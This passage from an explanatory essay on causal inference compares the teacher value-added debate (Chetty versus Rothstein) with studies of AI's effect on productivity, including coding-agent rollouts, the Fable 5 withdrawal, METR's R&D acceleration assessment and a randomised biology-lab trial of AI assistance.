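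They therefore looked at staff changes. Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes, and a teacher whose value-added score is 0.3 higher replaces one of the three teachers. If the scores are unbiased and the children are otherwise similar, the grade's average result should rise by 0.3/3 = 0.1. A rise of only 0.08 would mean a forecast coefficient of 0.8. Such changes are common. In a typical year, 30% of the teachers moved to another grade in the same school, 6% moved to another school in the district, and 6% left the district.

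The calculation uses the average of the whole grade because a principal may assign the new teacher different pupils than the old teacher would have had. Moving pupils between classes in the same grade doesn't change the grade's average. The researchers also left out the year before and the year after the change when they calculated the teachers' scores. Otherwise, a lucky class would have raised both the prediction and the result.

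The study covered more than 2.5 million children and over 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009, in grades three to eight. It estimated a forecast bias of 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1% on the 95% confidence interval. The bias was 5%, not distinguishable from zero, when the only controls were a pupil's own earlier scores, and more than 40% when earlier scores were left out. Last year's test scores thus seem to capture most of the sorting of pupils that would bias the estimates.

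All this assumes that the pupils don't change when the teachers do. If a neighbourhood is growing richer, for example, its school may attract better teachers and better-prepared children at the same time, and the teachers will get credit for the children's preparation as well as their own teaching. Chetty and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much from one year to the next, since few parents would change schools because a single teacher had left.

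### Parents' tax records

Chetty and colleagues ran a separate check using information that school districts don't have. They matched about 90% of the school records to federal tax data, which gave them parents' income, marital status, home ownership and retirement saving, and the mother's age when the child was born. They used these data to predict the part of each child's score that the ordinary controls had missed, then checked whether teachers with high value-added scores had pupils with higher predictions.

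Leaving out the parents' characteristics caused a forecast bias of only 0.2%. Children from richer families had teachers with slightly higher value-added scores, but this association disappeared after adjustment for the children's results from the previous year.

This result is more reassuring if the check could have found a large bias. The correlation between the tax-based predictions and teachers' scores was 0.014. If it had been 1, the bias would still have been only 14.9%, because last year's test scores already reflect most of the advantages of a rich family. A similar check with test scores from two years earlier could have shown a bias of about 60%, but it showed 2.2%. Neither check covers bias from a principal's private knowledge that a particular child is about to have a bad year.

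### Rothstein's objection

Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the study of staff changes with North Carolina data from 1997 to 2011. His data covered 79,466 combinations of school, grade, subject and year, compared with 59,770 in New York. Using the same method, he got almost the same result. When the analysis compared grades within the same school and year, the forecast coefficient was 1.030 in North Carolina and 0.957 in New York.

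Rothstein then applied a placebo test to the method. If staff changes are unrelated to changes in the pupils, the arrival of a better fifth-grade teacher shouldn't coincide with a rise in the children's fourth-grade scores. But for each point by which the teachers' average predicted value-added rose, the children's scores from the year before rose by 0.144 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) of 0.021. The same pattern appeared in New York and Los Angeles. It also appeared, more weakly, when he replaced earlier scores with a prediction based only on facts a teacher cannot have influenced, such as ethnicity, disability and eligibility for free lunches.

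Rothstein traced much of the problem to missing classrooms. A teacher who appears in the data for only one year has no other classes from which to calculate a score, so Chetty and colleagues had left such teachers and their pupils out of the grade's averages. In both places, better-prepared children tended to get teachers with higher scores. Leaving out a strong teacher and her well-prepared pupils therefore lowers both the grade's average value-added and its average test score, so the two averages move together even if she had no effect on her pupils' scores. Averaging over the whole grade was supposed to cancel the sorting of pupils among its classes, but leaving out some classes brings that sorting back into the analysis.

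When Rothstein put the missing classrooms back and gave their teachers the average value-added score of zero, the coefficient fell to 0.904. He adjusted for changes in the pupils' preparation in several ways and got values from 0.83 to 0.89. His preferred figure is around 0.85, a forecast bias of 15%.

A forecast bias of 15% may not sound like much. Its meaning for individual teachers depends on how the bias is distributed. Let μ be a teacher's true effect and b the lasting bias in that teacher's score. Rothstein shows that

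$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu) + \text{cov}(\mu, b)}{V(\mu) + V(b) + 2\,\text{cov}(\mu, b)}$$

where V is a variance and cov is a covariance, which is positive if better teachers also tend to have scores that are too high. If the bias is unrelated to true effects, both covariances are zero, and λ = 0.85 means that V(b) is about 18% of V(μ). If better teachers tend to get harder pupils, the covariance is negative and the same λ conceals more bias. With a correlation of −0.3, which another study of North Carolina had estimated, V(b) is 32% of V(μ). Rothstein's overall range for reasonable assumptions is 10 to 35%. Without any assumption about the correlation, it could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

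The formula is also awkward for the original study, because it implies that even a perfect forecast coefficient doesn't prove that individual scores are unbiased. With a correlation of −0.3, for example, λ is exactly 1 when the variance of the bias is 9% of the variance of true effects.

Rothstein calculated how this bias would affect a district that penalises the bottom tenth of its teachers. Even with unlimited data, and therefore no noise, more than a quarter of the teachers penalised would not belong in the bottom tenth. With the negative correlation, the share would be over a third. Teachers would also have a reason to refuse classes that hurt their scores.

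### The reply and what remains in dispute

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, responded that earlier test scores are unsuitable for a placebo test here because they are also used to calculate value-added. For example, a school's maths results might be unusually good in 1993, perhaps because the curriculum happened to match the test. This raises the value-added score of a fifth-grade teacher who worked there that year. She leaves after the 1994 school year, and her replacement comes from elsewhere, so his score was not raised in the same way. Average predicted value-added therefore falls from 1994 to 1995. The pupils' earlier scores fall too, because the fifth-graders of 1994 were in fourth grade in the lucky year and those of 1995 were not. The placebo test fails, even though the two groups of children are equally able and the comparison of their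 fifth-grade results is sound.

They simulated schools in which pupils got their teachers at random and the true forecast coefficient was 1. The method estimated this coefficient correctly, but the placebo test still gave a false effect of 0.138, close to what Rothstein had found. In the real New York data, the placebo effect was 0.171. It fell to 0.052, indistinguishable from zero, when they left out teachers who had moved up a grade along with their pupils.

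The forecast coefficient hardly changed. If the placebo effect had reflected real differences between the children, removing it should have lowered the coefficient. In the strictest version of the analysis, it should have dropped from 0.957 to about 0.83, but it was 0.942. This is good evidence that most of the link with earlier scores in New York was an artefact. But these analyses still leave out the missing classrooms, so they don't answer Rothstein's other complaint.

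Chetty and colleagues objected to filling in missing classrooms by treating every unknown teacher as average. Teachers in the same school resemble one another, with a correlation of about 0.2. If a weak teacher leaves and someone with no record arrives, the newcomer is probably somewhat below average too. Treating the newcomer as average exaggerates the predicted improvement, which makes the forecast look worse than it is. In a simulation with 20% of the teacher scores missing, this mistake alone reduced the coefficient from 1 to about 0.93. They preferred to use only grades where no teacher's score was missing.

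| Treatment of classrooms without a score | New York | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.974 | 1.097 |
| Include them, with a score of zero | 0.877 | 0.936 |
| Use only grades with no missing scores | 0.990 | 1.081 |

The forecast coefficients in the table come from comparisons across all schools in the same year. Scoring unknown teachers at zero lowers the coefficient by 0.10 in New York, and the artefact in the simulation accounts for about 0.07 of that drop. In North Carolina, the coefficient falls by 0.16. The artefact would be larger there because 27% of the data were missing instead of 16%, but it may not explain the whole drop.

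Results from the grades with complete data support Chetty and colleagues. Their 95% interval for New York runs from about 0.90 to 1.08, which excludes Rothstein's preferred figure. Rothstein replies that these estimates are imprecise and don't compare grades within the same school and year. The estimates also come from less than a third of the grades, which may not be typical, although Chetty and colleagues say the New York schools resembled the rest of the district.

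The two sides largely agree about the data. Each reproduced the other's main results, and the patterns were similar in New York, North Carolina and Los Angeles. The one factual difference concerns pupils' backgrounds. In North Carolina, changes in teachers went with small changes in pupils' demographic characteristics, whereas Chetty and colleagues, who tested parents' characteristics instead, found no such link in New York. The North Carolina link disappeared when Rothstein included all the classrooms, so leaving some out probably caused it.

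Most of the dispute is about whether to adjust for changes in earlier scores and how to treat teachers with no record. The data can't settle either question without further assumptions. These choices can lower the forecast coefficient from about 1 to about 0.85, so it is reasonable to conclude that, on average, at least 85% of a predicted difference between teachers is real.

Whether that is good enough depends on the purpose. Chetty and colleagues argue that a district deciding whether to use value-added at all should care about forecast bias, because a bias of 10% reduces the expected benefit of selecting teachers by 10%. A teacher facing dismissal cares about the error in their own score. The study of staff changes acknowledges that it does not estimate this error directly, and Rothstein's figures depend on an uncertain correlation. Individual teachers may therefore still be treated unfairly,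 even if Chetty and colleagues are right about the average.

### Random assignment

Random assignment would make most of these arguments unnecessary. Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published a randomized experiment from Los Angeles in 2008. They paired teachers who taught the same subject in the same grade of the same school, and a lottery decided who got which class. They had already calculated each teacher's value-added from earlier years, when principals had assigned pupils in the usual way, so they could compare the predicted difference within each pair with the actual difference in the classes' results at the end of the year. Kane and others reported a second randomized experiment in 2013 for the Measures of Effective Teaching project, the Gates Foundation's study of teacher evaluation.

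According to Chetty and colleagues, the Los Angeles experiment found no evidence of forecast bias, but such experiments are imprecise. Rothstein puts the standard errors of their forecast coefficients at about 0.2 or more. With a standard error of 0.2, an estimate of exactly 1 would have a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.4. His 2009 simulations had suggested that the true coefficient was between 0.6 and 1, so the experiments could hardly narrow the range. An experiment with a standard error of 0.2 would need about 35 times as many pairs to match the New York study's standard error of 0.034. This is why economists put so much work into studying staff changes, despite the stronger assumptions involved.

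Even after random assignment, some pupils are also taught by a teacher other than the one they were assigned, because children change classes, parents complain, and teachers go on leave. Suppose a fifth of the pupils in each of two classes end up with the other class's teacher. The class assigned to the better teacher then gets 80% of its teaching from her and 20% from her colleague, and the other class gets the reverse. The difference between the classes is therefore 60% of the difference between the teachers. An analyst who ignored the swaps would report a forecast coefficient of 0.6 even if the value-added scores were perfectly accurate.

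Regrouping the pupils by the teacher they actually had would be worse, because those who moved probably did so for a reason, and the comparison would no longer be random. The usual remedy is to compare the classes as originally assigned, then divide the difference in results by the share of the intended difference in teaching that actually occurred, here 0.6. This works if the lottery affected the pupils' results only through their teacher. The division also enlarges the chance error, which makes the estimate less precise.

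The results also depend on which principals take part. A principal who is willing to assign two teachers to their classes by lot presumably thinks that either teacher could manage either class. Bias may be worst in schools where the principal would refuse, such as those where one teacher always takes the children with behavioural problems.

### Comparing teachers in different schools

Experiments that randomise within a school can only validate comparisons within that school. Suppose parents at one school pay for private tutors, which adds 0.15 to every child's score beyond what earlier results predict. Two teachers there have true effects of +0.05 and −0.05, but get value-added scores of 0.20 and 0.10. At a second school, without tutors, two teachers with true effects of +0.05 and −0.05 get value-added scores that match those effects. Randomly assigning students to the two teachers at either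 school would confirm the predicted difference of 0.10. But the weaker teacher at the first school would still rank above the stronger teacher at the second.

The risk of bias is greater between schools because families sort themselves mainly by choosing where to live. Rothstein found that, within a North Carolina school, a teacher whose predicted value-added was one standard deviation higher had pupils whose earlier scores were only 0.03 standard deviations higher. Between schools, the corresponding difference was 0.39. Schools with well-prepared children may attract better teachers, but the value-added scores may also include some of the advantages of those children's homes. Randomising within schools can't separate these two explanations.

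Many commonly quoted value-added scores include differences between schools. In Hanushek and Rivkin's table, the standard deviation for the teachers in Kane and Staiger's study is 0.18 to 0.22, which is larger than most of the others and is the only entry not estimated within schools. However, Chetty and colleagues estimate that 85% of the variation in teachers' value-added in New York lies within schools, which limits how much false comparisons between schools could distort the results there.

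Teachers who change schools provide some evidence about bias. If a teacher's score depended heavily on the families at her old school, it should overpredict her results at a school with poorer families. Chetty and colleagues found no sign of this when they excluded teachers who only changed grades within a school, as the forecast coefficient was 0.968. But some of the remaining teachers were joining or leaving the district, and their scores may have come from a single school. Rothstein cites a less favourable analysis from Boston, which used value-added to predict whole schools' effects on their pupils and found a coefficient of 0.86 with a standard error of 0.08. A more powerful test in the same study rejected the hypothesis that the scores were free of bias.

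### Checks for other kinds of work

Analysts can use most of these methods wherever they try to credit a result to a person, an organisation or a tool.

- Estimate the effect on something that happened before the treatment, using data that played no part in calculating the treatment's score. For a coding assistant, this could be the number of bugs that programmers fixed in the months before they got it.
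- Shuffle the treatment labels at random many times and run the whole analysis again each time, to see how large the "effects" are when there is nothing to find. With AI, the labels would be the records of which employees used a chatbot.
- Find a predictor of success that the model leaves out, and check whether it is related to the estimated effect among otherwise similar people. It is also worth calculating how much bias the check could have revealed, as Chetty and colleagues did with the tax records. A firm that adjusts for last quarter's output could try its employees' scores on the aptitude test they took when they were hired.
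- When the treatment changes for reasons unrelated to the people affected, predict the change in results beforehand and compare it with what happens, keeping everyone in the average. The withdrawal of an AI model could serve this purpose.
- Randomise in a small part of the organisation and see whether the estimate from ordinary records predicts the outcome. A company could allocate some AI licences by lottery and compare the gain with the one it had calculated from volunteers.
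- Repeat the analysis with each defensible treatment of missing cases, and publish all the answers. In an AI study, the missing cases might be tasks that people abandoned before anyone recorded a result.

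## Comparing people who use AI with people who do not

Most records of AI at work come from people who chose whether to use it. Like a school district's test scores, these records are plentiful and cheap but have the problem of nonrandom assignment.

### Who takes up AI, and for which tasks

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied engineers at Microsoft, where all three work. They knew who could have used Copilot CLI, an agent that writes and edits code on typed instructions, and who did. Busy engineers were more likely to try it. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) per week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had created none. Engineers who had used an older form of Copilot on more than 60 days in the previous 13 weeks had 83% higher odds than those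 who had not used it at all. The strongest predictor was colleagues' use. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used the tool, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had.

A simple comparison of users with non-users would overstate the uplift by crediting the tool with the extra changes that busy engineers would have merged anyway. Enthusiasm for new tools probably also inflates the estimate, if keen people work harder. Seniority may lower it, because senior engineers tried Copilot CLI more often than junior ones but spend more time on design and on reviewing other people's work, which adds nothing to their own count of merged changes. The comparison will also understate the uplift if people turn to AI because they are struggling.

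The choice of tasks can bias the comparison in either direction. If people give AI the routine work and keep the difficult work for themselves, AI-assisted tasks will look quick and successful whatever AI contributes. If they save the strongest model for the hardest problems, that model may look worse than a weaker one. People also tend to use AI where they expect it to help most. Because of this selection on gains, the average effect would be larger on the tasks they chose than on the rest. A company therefore couldn't use even a perfect measurement of the effect on chosen tasks to predict what would happen if everyone used AI for everything.

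In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) gives examples from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After Anthropic released its Opus 5 model in July 2026, the share of AI-assisted changes that failed an automated check seemed to drop from 22.8% to 11.0%, but this was because the mix of developers submitting work had changed. When Hua compared the same developers before and after five such upgrades, the failure rate barely changed.

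Hua also compared how often developers merged changes within seven days when they used Fable 5 and when they used the older Opus 4.8:

| Changes compared | Fable 5 minus Opus 4.8 (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | −2.6 | −4.6 to −0.5 |
| Changes from the same day | −2.3 | −4.2 to −0.3 |
| Changes by the same developer | −2.1 | −4.9 to +0.6 |
| Changes by the same developer in the same project | −0.9 | −3.5 to +1.7 |

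The newer model looks worse in the first row of the table, and the difference shrinks in later rows. Some of that shrinkage may be due to chance, since the intervals overlap. But in a related sample, differences between developers accounted for about 42% of the variation in whether a change was merged promptly, so a comparison that ignores who submitted each change is largely a comparison of developers.

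### Difference-in-differences

If we have records from before anyone had the tool, we can subtract the gap that already existed. Suppose these are the average numbers of changes that engineers merged per month:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers who adopted the tool | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Engineers who did not | 15 | 18 | +3 |

Comparing the two groups afterwards gives a difference of 8, but 5 of that existed already. Comparing adopters with their own past gives 6, but the other engineers improved by 3 without the tool, perhaps because a holiday period had ended. The difference-in-differences estimate removes both:

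$$\text{effect} = (26 - 20) - (18 - 15) = 3$$

This is right if the adopters would have gone from 20 to 23 without the tool, an assumption known as parallel trends. The groups can differ in starting level and skill, as long as the gap between them would have stayed the same without the tool. The gain-score model makes the same assumption about two classes of pupils.

The units matter here too. The non-adopters improved by 20%. If the adopters would also have improved by 20% without the tool, they would have reached 24, and the tool added only 2. The four numbers can't show whether the adopters would have matched the non-adopters' absolute gain or their percentage gain.

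Records from before anyone had the tool provide a placebo test, because the estimated effect for that period should be zero. Suppose that in the period before the table begins, the adopters merged 17 changes a month and the others merged 12. Both groups would then have risen by 3 by the start of the table, and the same calculation would correctly give an effect of zero. If the others had instead been level at 15, the calculation would give a false effect of 3. The adopters would already have been pulling ahead at a rate that could account for the whole estimate. Researchers use the same logic when they check whether fifth-grade teachers appear to affect fourth-grade gains.

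Passing the test doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Some engineers will open a coding agent for the first time because they have just started a big project. Their output would then jump in the week they adopted the tool, with nothing unusual beforehand.

### Firms that adopted at different times

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a staggered difference-in-differences design to study 718 firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all. Their data, from a company called Jellyfish that sells software for tracking engineering teams, covered about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared early adopters with firms that adopted later or never did. They did this separately for coding assistants, which suggest code or answer questions, and for agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision.

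After firms adopted agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, made 20% more commits and submitted 23% more pull requests. After firms adopted assistants, the increases were 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the increase in commits was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Finished output rose less. Chen and Stratton counted the larger projects that firms completed and the tasks that they resolved in their tracking systems, which happens once the code is in use. Both counts rose slightly after adoption, but the increases could have been due to chance. For agents, the researchers could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They also checked whether the tasks had become bigger, but found no change in the time that a model predicted an engineer would need for each one.

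Code review seems to explain part of the shortfall. Another engineer usually has to check new code before it goes into use. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

A bottleneck like this would distort a comparison of users and non-users inside one firm. If the non-users spend time checking the users' extra code, they write less of their own, and the gap between the groups exaggerates what AI added. Comparing whole firms avoids this problem, but the result is an average that includes engineers who never use the tool. If half the engineers use an agent and each writes 40% more code, the firm's code output rises by only 20%.

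The design is valid only if early adopters were on the same growth path as the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that the date of adoption depends on how long a firm takes over legal approval, security checks and small pilots, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible for two firms that adopted a few months apart, but less so for a firm that never adopted.

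Comparing trends before adoption is a placebo test of this assumption, because a tool that a firm hasn't bought yet cannot speed up its engineers. If future adopters were already growing faster than other firms, the estimates would include some of that growth. The test would miss the effect of a new head of engineering who bought AI tools and reorganised the teams in the same month.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for the gap between code and finished output, because it would have to affect the two outcomes differently. If fast-growing firms had adopted AI early, both estimates would be too high, and the true effect on finished output would be even smaller.

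### Microsoft's rollout

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also estimated how much the new tools changed what engineers produced. They selected engineers who used Copilot CLI or Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the week of 5 January 2026, when use at Microsoft began to rise quickly. They tracked the code changes these engineers merged until 29 April. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures what command-line agents added to older AI tools.

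The researchers divided engineers who had never used either agent into ten random groups. They used the 15 months before January to find a combination of these groups that closely tracked the future adopters, and projected it forward to estimate what the adopters would have merged without the agents. This synthetic control is more flexible than the four-number calculation because the adopters need not follow the same trend as the other engineers, as long as the relationship between them would have stayed the same.

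The adopters merged 24.0% more changes than projected (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The increase was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April. That drop could easily be noise, so there is no clear sign that the effect faded as the novelty wore off.

To check for an earlier trend, the researchers reran the analysis as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. Without such a trend, the adopters' output in the following months should have matched the projection. It nearly did, with an estimated effect of −1.1% and an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%. A drift of a few per cent could have gone undetected, but not one large enough to explain the 24%.

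The comparison group consists of people who never used the agents, so membership depends on what people did after January. This could inflate the estimate, though it is hard to say by how much. For example, an engineer who moved into management in February would merge less code and have little reason to try a coding agent, so they would count as a non-user. The adopters, by contrast, were all at work and using a coding tool in the first full week of the year. The placebo test cannot detect this problem because the future manager was still writing code in October.

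Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. In weeks when engineers used a coding agent on three days, they merged 15.0% more changes than in weeks when they didn't use one. In weeks with five or more days of use, they merged 50.1% more. Comparing engineers with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, but their work also varies from week to week. An engineer who spends a week in planning meetings uses no coding agent and merges little code. The researchers therefore treat the pattern as an association.

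The difference between the two agents is another reason for caution. Weeks with Copilot CLI had 24.9% more merged changes than weeks without any agent, and weeks with Claude Code had 11.4% more, even though developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for such work. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI suits Microsoft better because a Microsoft subsidiary makes it.

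Microsoft's 24% is close to Chen and Stratton's 23% for pull requests, but one doesn't confirm the other because they cover different groups. Microsoft's figure is for active engineers who tried the agents early, while Chen and Stratton's is an average over whole firms. Neither figure measures the size of the changes, so if agents lead people to submit work in smaller pieces, the count goes up even if they get no more work done.

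### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to cut off every customer for 19 days. The cutoff is probably the closest parallel in AI to a teacher leaving a school, because its cause was unrelated to how the people affected were doing.

Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those first three days with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Hua could tell which model developers had used because Claude Code can add a line naming it to a pull request. The outcome was the share of changes that developers merged within seven days.

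The withdrawal changed which model people used. Fable 5 appeared in 82.3% of the first group's labelled changes while it was available, 0.9% during the withdrawal, and 26.9% after access returned. Most of the changes during the withdrawal were labelled Opus 4.8, so the study compares a newer model with an older one. Fable 5 scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of programming tasks.

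Hua measured the gap between the two groups of developers in each period, then subtracted the gap during the withdrawal of Fable 5 from the average gap in the two periods with access. One period with access came before the withdrawal and the other after it, so some of any steady drift between the groups cancels out. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

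As a placebo test, Hua compared the two weeks before the release with the withdrawal period, since nobody had Fable 5 in either. The estimate was −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. The interval includes zero, but the estimate is further from zero than the main estimate, so the design can't reliably detect an effect of one or two points.

The timing was forced, so these developers did not stop using Fable 5 because they had run out of hard problems or moved to an easier project. This addresses the most obvious objection to comparing users and non-users. However, they had chosen to try the model within three days of its release, so the result applies to early adopters. They also chose whether to go back to it, and Anthropic at first limited how much of their weekly allowance subscribers could use on it.

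There was also only one withdrawal, so anything else that affected Fable 5 users but not Opus users during those 19 days would look like an effect of the model. Researchers who study teachers can average over thousands of staff changes in different schools and years, so unrelated local events tend to cancel out.

Developers didn't use Fable 5 for everything, so Hua also estimated its effect on the changes they made with it. Use was 54 percentage points higher in the periods with access, so Hua divided the estimated effect of access by 0.54, the same kind of correction used when pupils switch classes after a lottery. This gives 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

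Hua then compared the same developers' Fable 5 changes with their other changes, although the developers had chosen which model to use for each one. The difference was again 2.7 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +6.1. In the terms of the teacher research, the self-selected difference predicted the forced one almost perfectly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the two estimates share much of their data and the forced one is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or nearly three times as large.

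Merging within a week is a weak outcome. In a sample of 2,019 changes, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. During the withdrawal, the Fable 5 group merged about 92% of its changes within a week, so no model could have raised the rate by more than about 8 points. The upper end of Hua's main interval, 4.3 points, would mean that with Fable 5, the group merged about half of the changes it would otherwise have left unmerged after a week.

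Hua looked for the model's name in the description of each change, but only about 1% of merged changes made with Claude Code named it there. During the withdrawal, 253 members of the Fable 5 group submitted changes, but only 84 submitted any with a Claude label. When Hua included every change, labelled or not, the estimate was 0.5 points, with an interval from −2.3 to +3.3. But labelled Fable 5 work made up only 14% of these changes in the first three days and 2% after access returned, so even a substantial effect would be hard to see.

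The number of changes opened might have been a better outcome than the share merged. Developers in the Fable 5 group each opened an average of 4.8 changes a day before the release, 5.0 during the withdrawal and 5.2 afterwards, which shows no obvious slowdown. Hua had no reliable comparison group for this outcome, because the sampling method made the other developers' activity appear to fall throughout the period.

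Hua also compared 1,208 developers in the week before and the week after each of five upgrades from one Claude model to the next. The merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. This estimate is much more precise, but the developers had chosen to switch.

The title of Hua's paper overstates the evidence. The results make it unlikely that better models greatly increase the share of changes that developers merge, which was already high. They provide little evidence about whether Fable 5 saved time or let people attempt harder work. METR's pilot, which did measure time, found that people worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, though Opus 4.6 is older than Opus 4.8.

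### A whole company with no control group

For some questions, there is no comparison group. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, attempts to estimate how much AI has sped up research across a whole company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

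Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main public evidence for the conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

The choice of analysis affects the estimate at least as much as noise does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

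METR has only the top row of the table of four numbers, which shows how fast Anthropic progressed before and after. It has to assume how fast the company would have progressed without AI. Other AI companies can't supply the bottom row because they also use AI in their research.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. If progress is at the lowest estimate, 1.1 times the old rate, AI would be adding 0.08 times the old rate. At the highest estimate, 2.9 times, it would be adding about 1.5 times the old rate.

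Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version. METR's conclusion may well be right, since its staff saw much more than the public has.

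According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets when progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much and automated research is a plausible cause. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. The benchmark estimates fall both above and below a twofold speedup, so without the evidence that Anthropic withheld, they can't settle whether it has met the threshold.

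## Randomised trials of AI assistance in biology

Randomly assigning access to AI removes self-selection, but it doesn't guarantee a clear result. In the largest public trial of AI in a biology laboratory, only nine of 153 people completed the main task, four with AI and five without it.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, an American research nonprofit, ran the trial in the summer of 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes it in full. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Over eight weeks they spent 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, each working alone on five tasks with goals but no instructions. Together the tasks resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the materials were low-risk.

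Every participant took a four-hour course in using AI models. The trial then randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measures what they could contribute without that protection.

The researchers registered their main outcome before the first session, and their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. The staff who scored the samples didn't know either, although the participants did. This blinding mattered because the researchers changed some of the rules after the trial began. For example, they lowered the standard for one task after the last session, because the materials they had handed out made the original standard unrealistic. Since they still didn't know who had used AI, they couldn't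 pick a standard that favoured one group.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) succeeded at all three.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
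| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 | 63 | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 42 | 53 | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 | 12 | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 9 | 14 | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 5 | 8 | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

### How little nine successes can establish

The main comparison has a P value of 0.759. If AI made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group at least four of the nine successes about 76% of the time. The internet group had five successes. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead, but it would have needed 13 in total to reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance, P below 0.05.

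The interval in the first row of the table is the better summary. AI may have cut the novices' chances to a quarter of what they would have been, or multiplied them by 2.6. So the result is decent evidence against a fivefold effect, but almost no evidence about whether AI helps a little.

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. The researchers planned for 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would succeed, or roughly 14 and 31 people. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds. If AI had doubled the odds, raising the success rate to about 12%, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

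Other specialists were too optimistic as well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected predictions of the outcome from 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%.

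Success was rare because a participant had to pass three tasks, two of which most people failed. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, multiplying the internet group's three success rates would give the expected share passing all three, which is about 1%, or one person. Five people completed all three, so the same few able novices probably did well at everything, and the main result depends heavily on which group happened to get them.

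The lottery also left the groups uneven in education. Twelve people in the AI group had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against three in the internet group. A split that uneven happens by chance about 3% of the time, which is unremarkable given that the researchers compared the groups on more than twenty characteristics. The confidence interval already allows for chance imbalances, but if graduates are better at laboratory work, this one helped the AI group. The two groups scored almost equally on a test of nonverbal reasoning, which predicted success at cell culture. The test score would have been a useful covariate to adjust for if the researchers had given the test at the start instead of the end.

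### Partial progress

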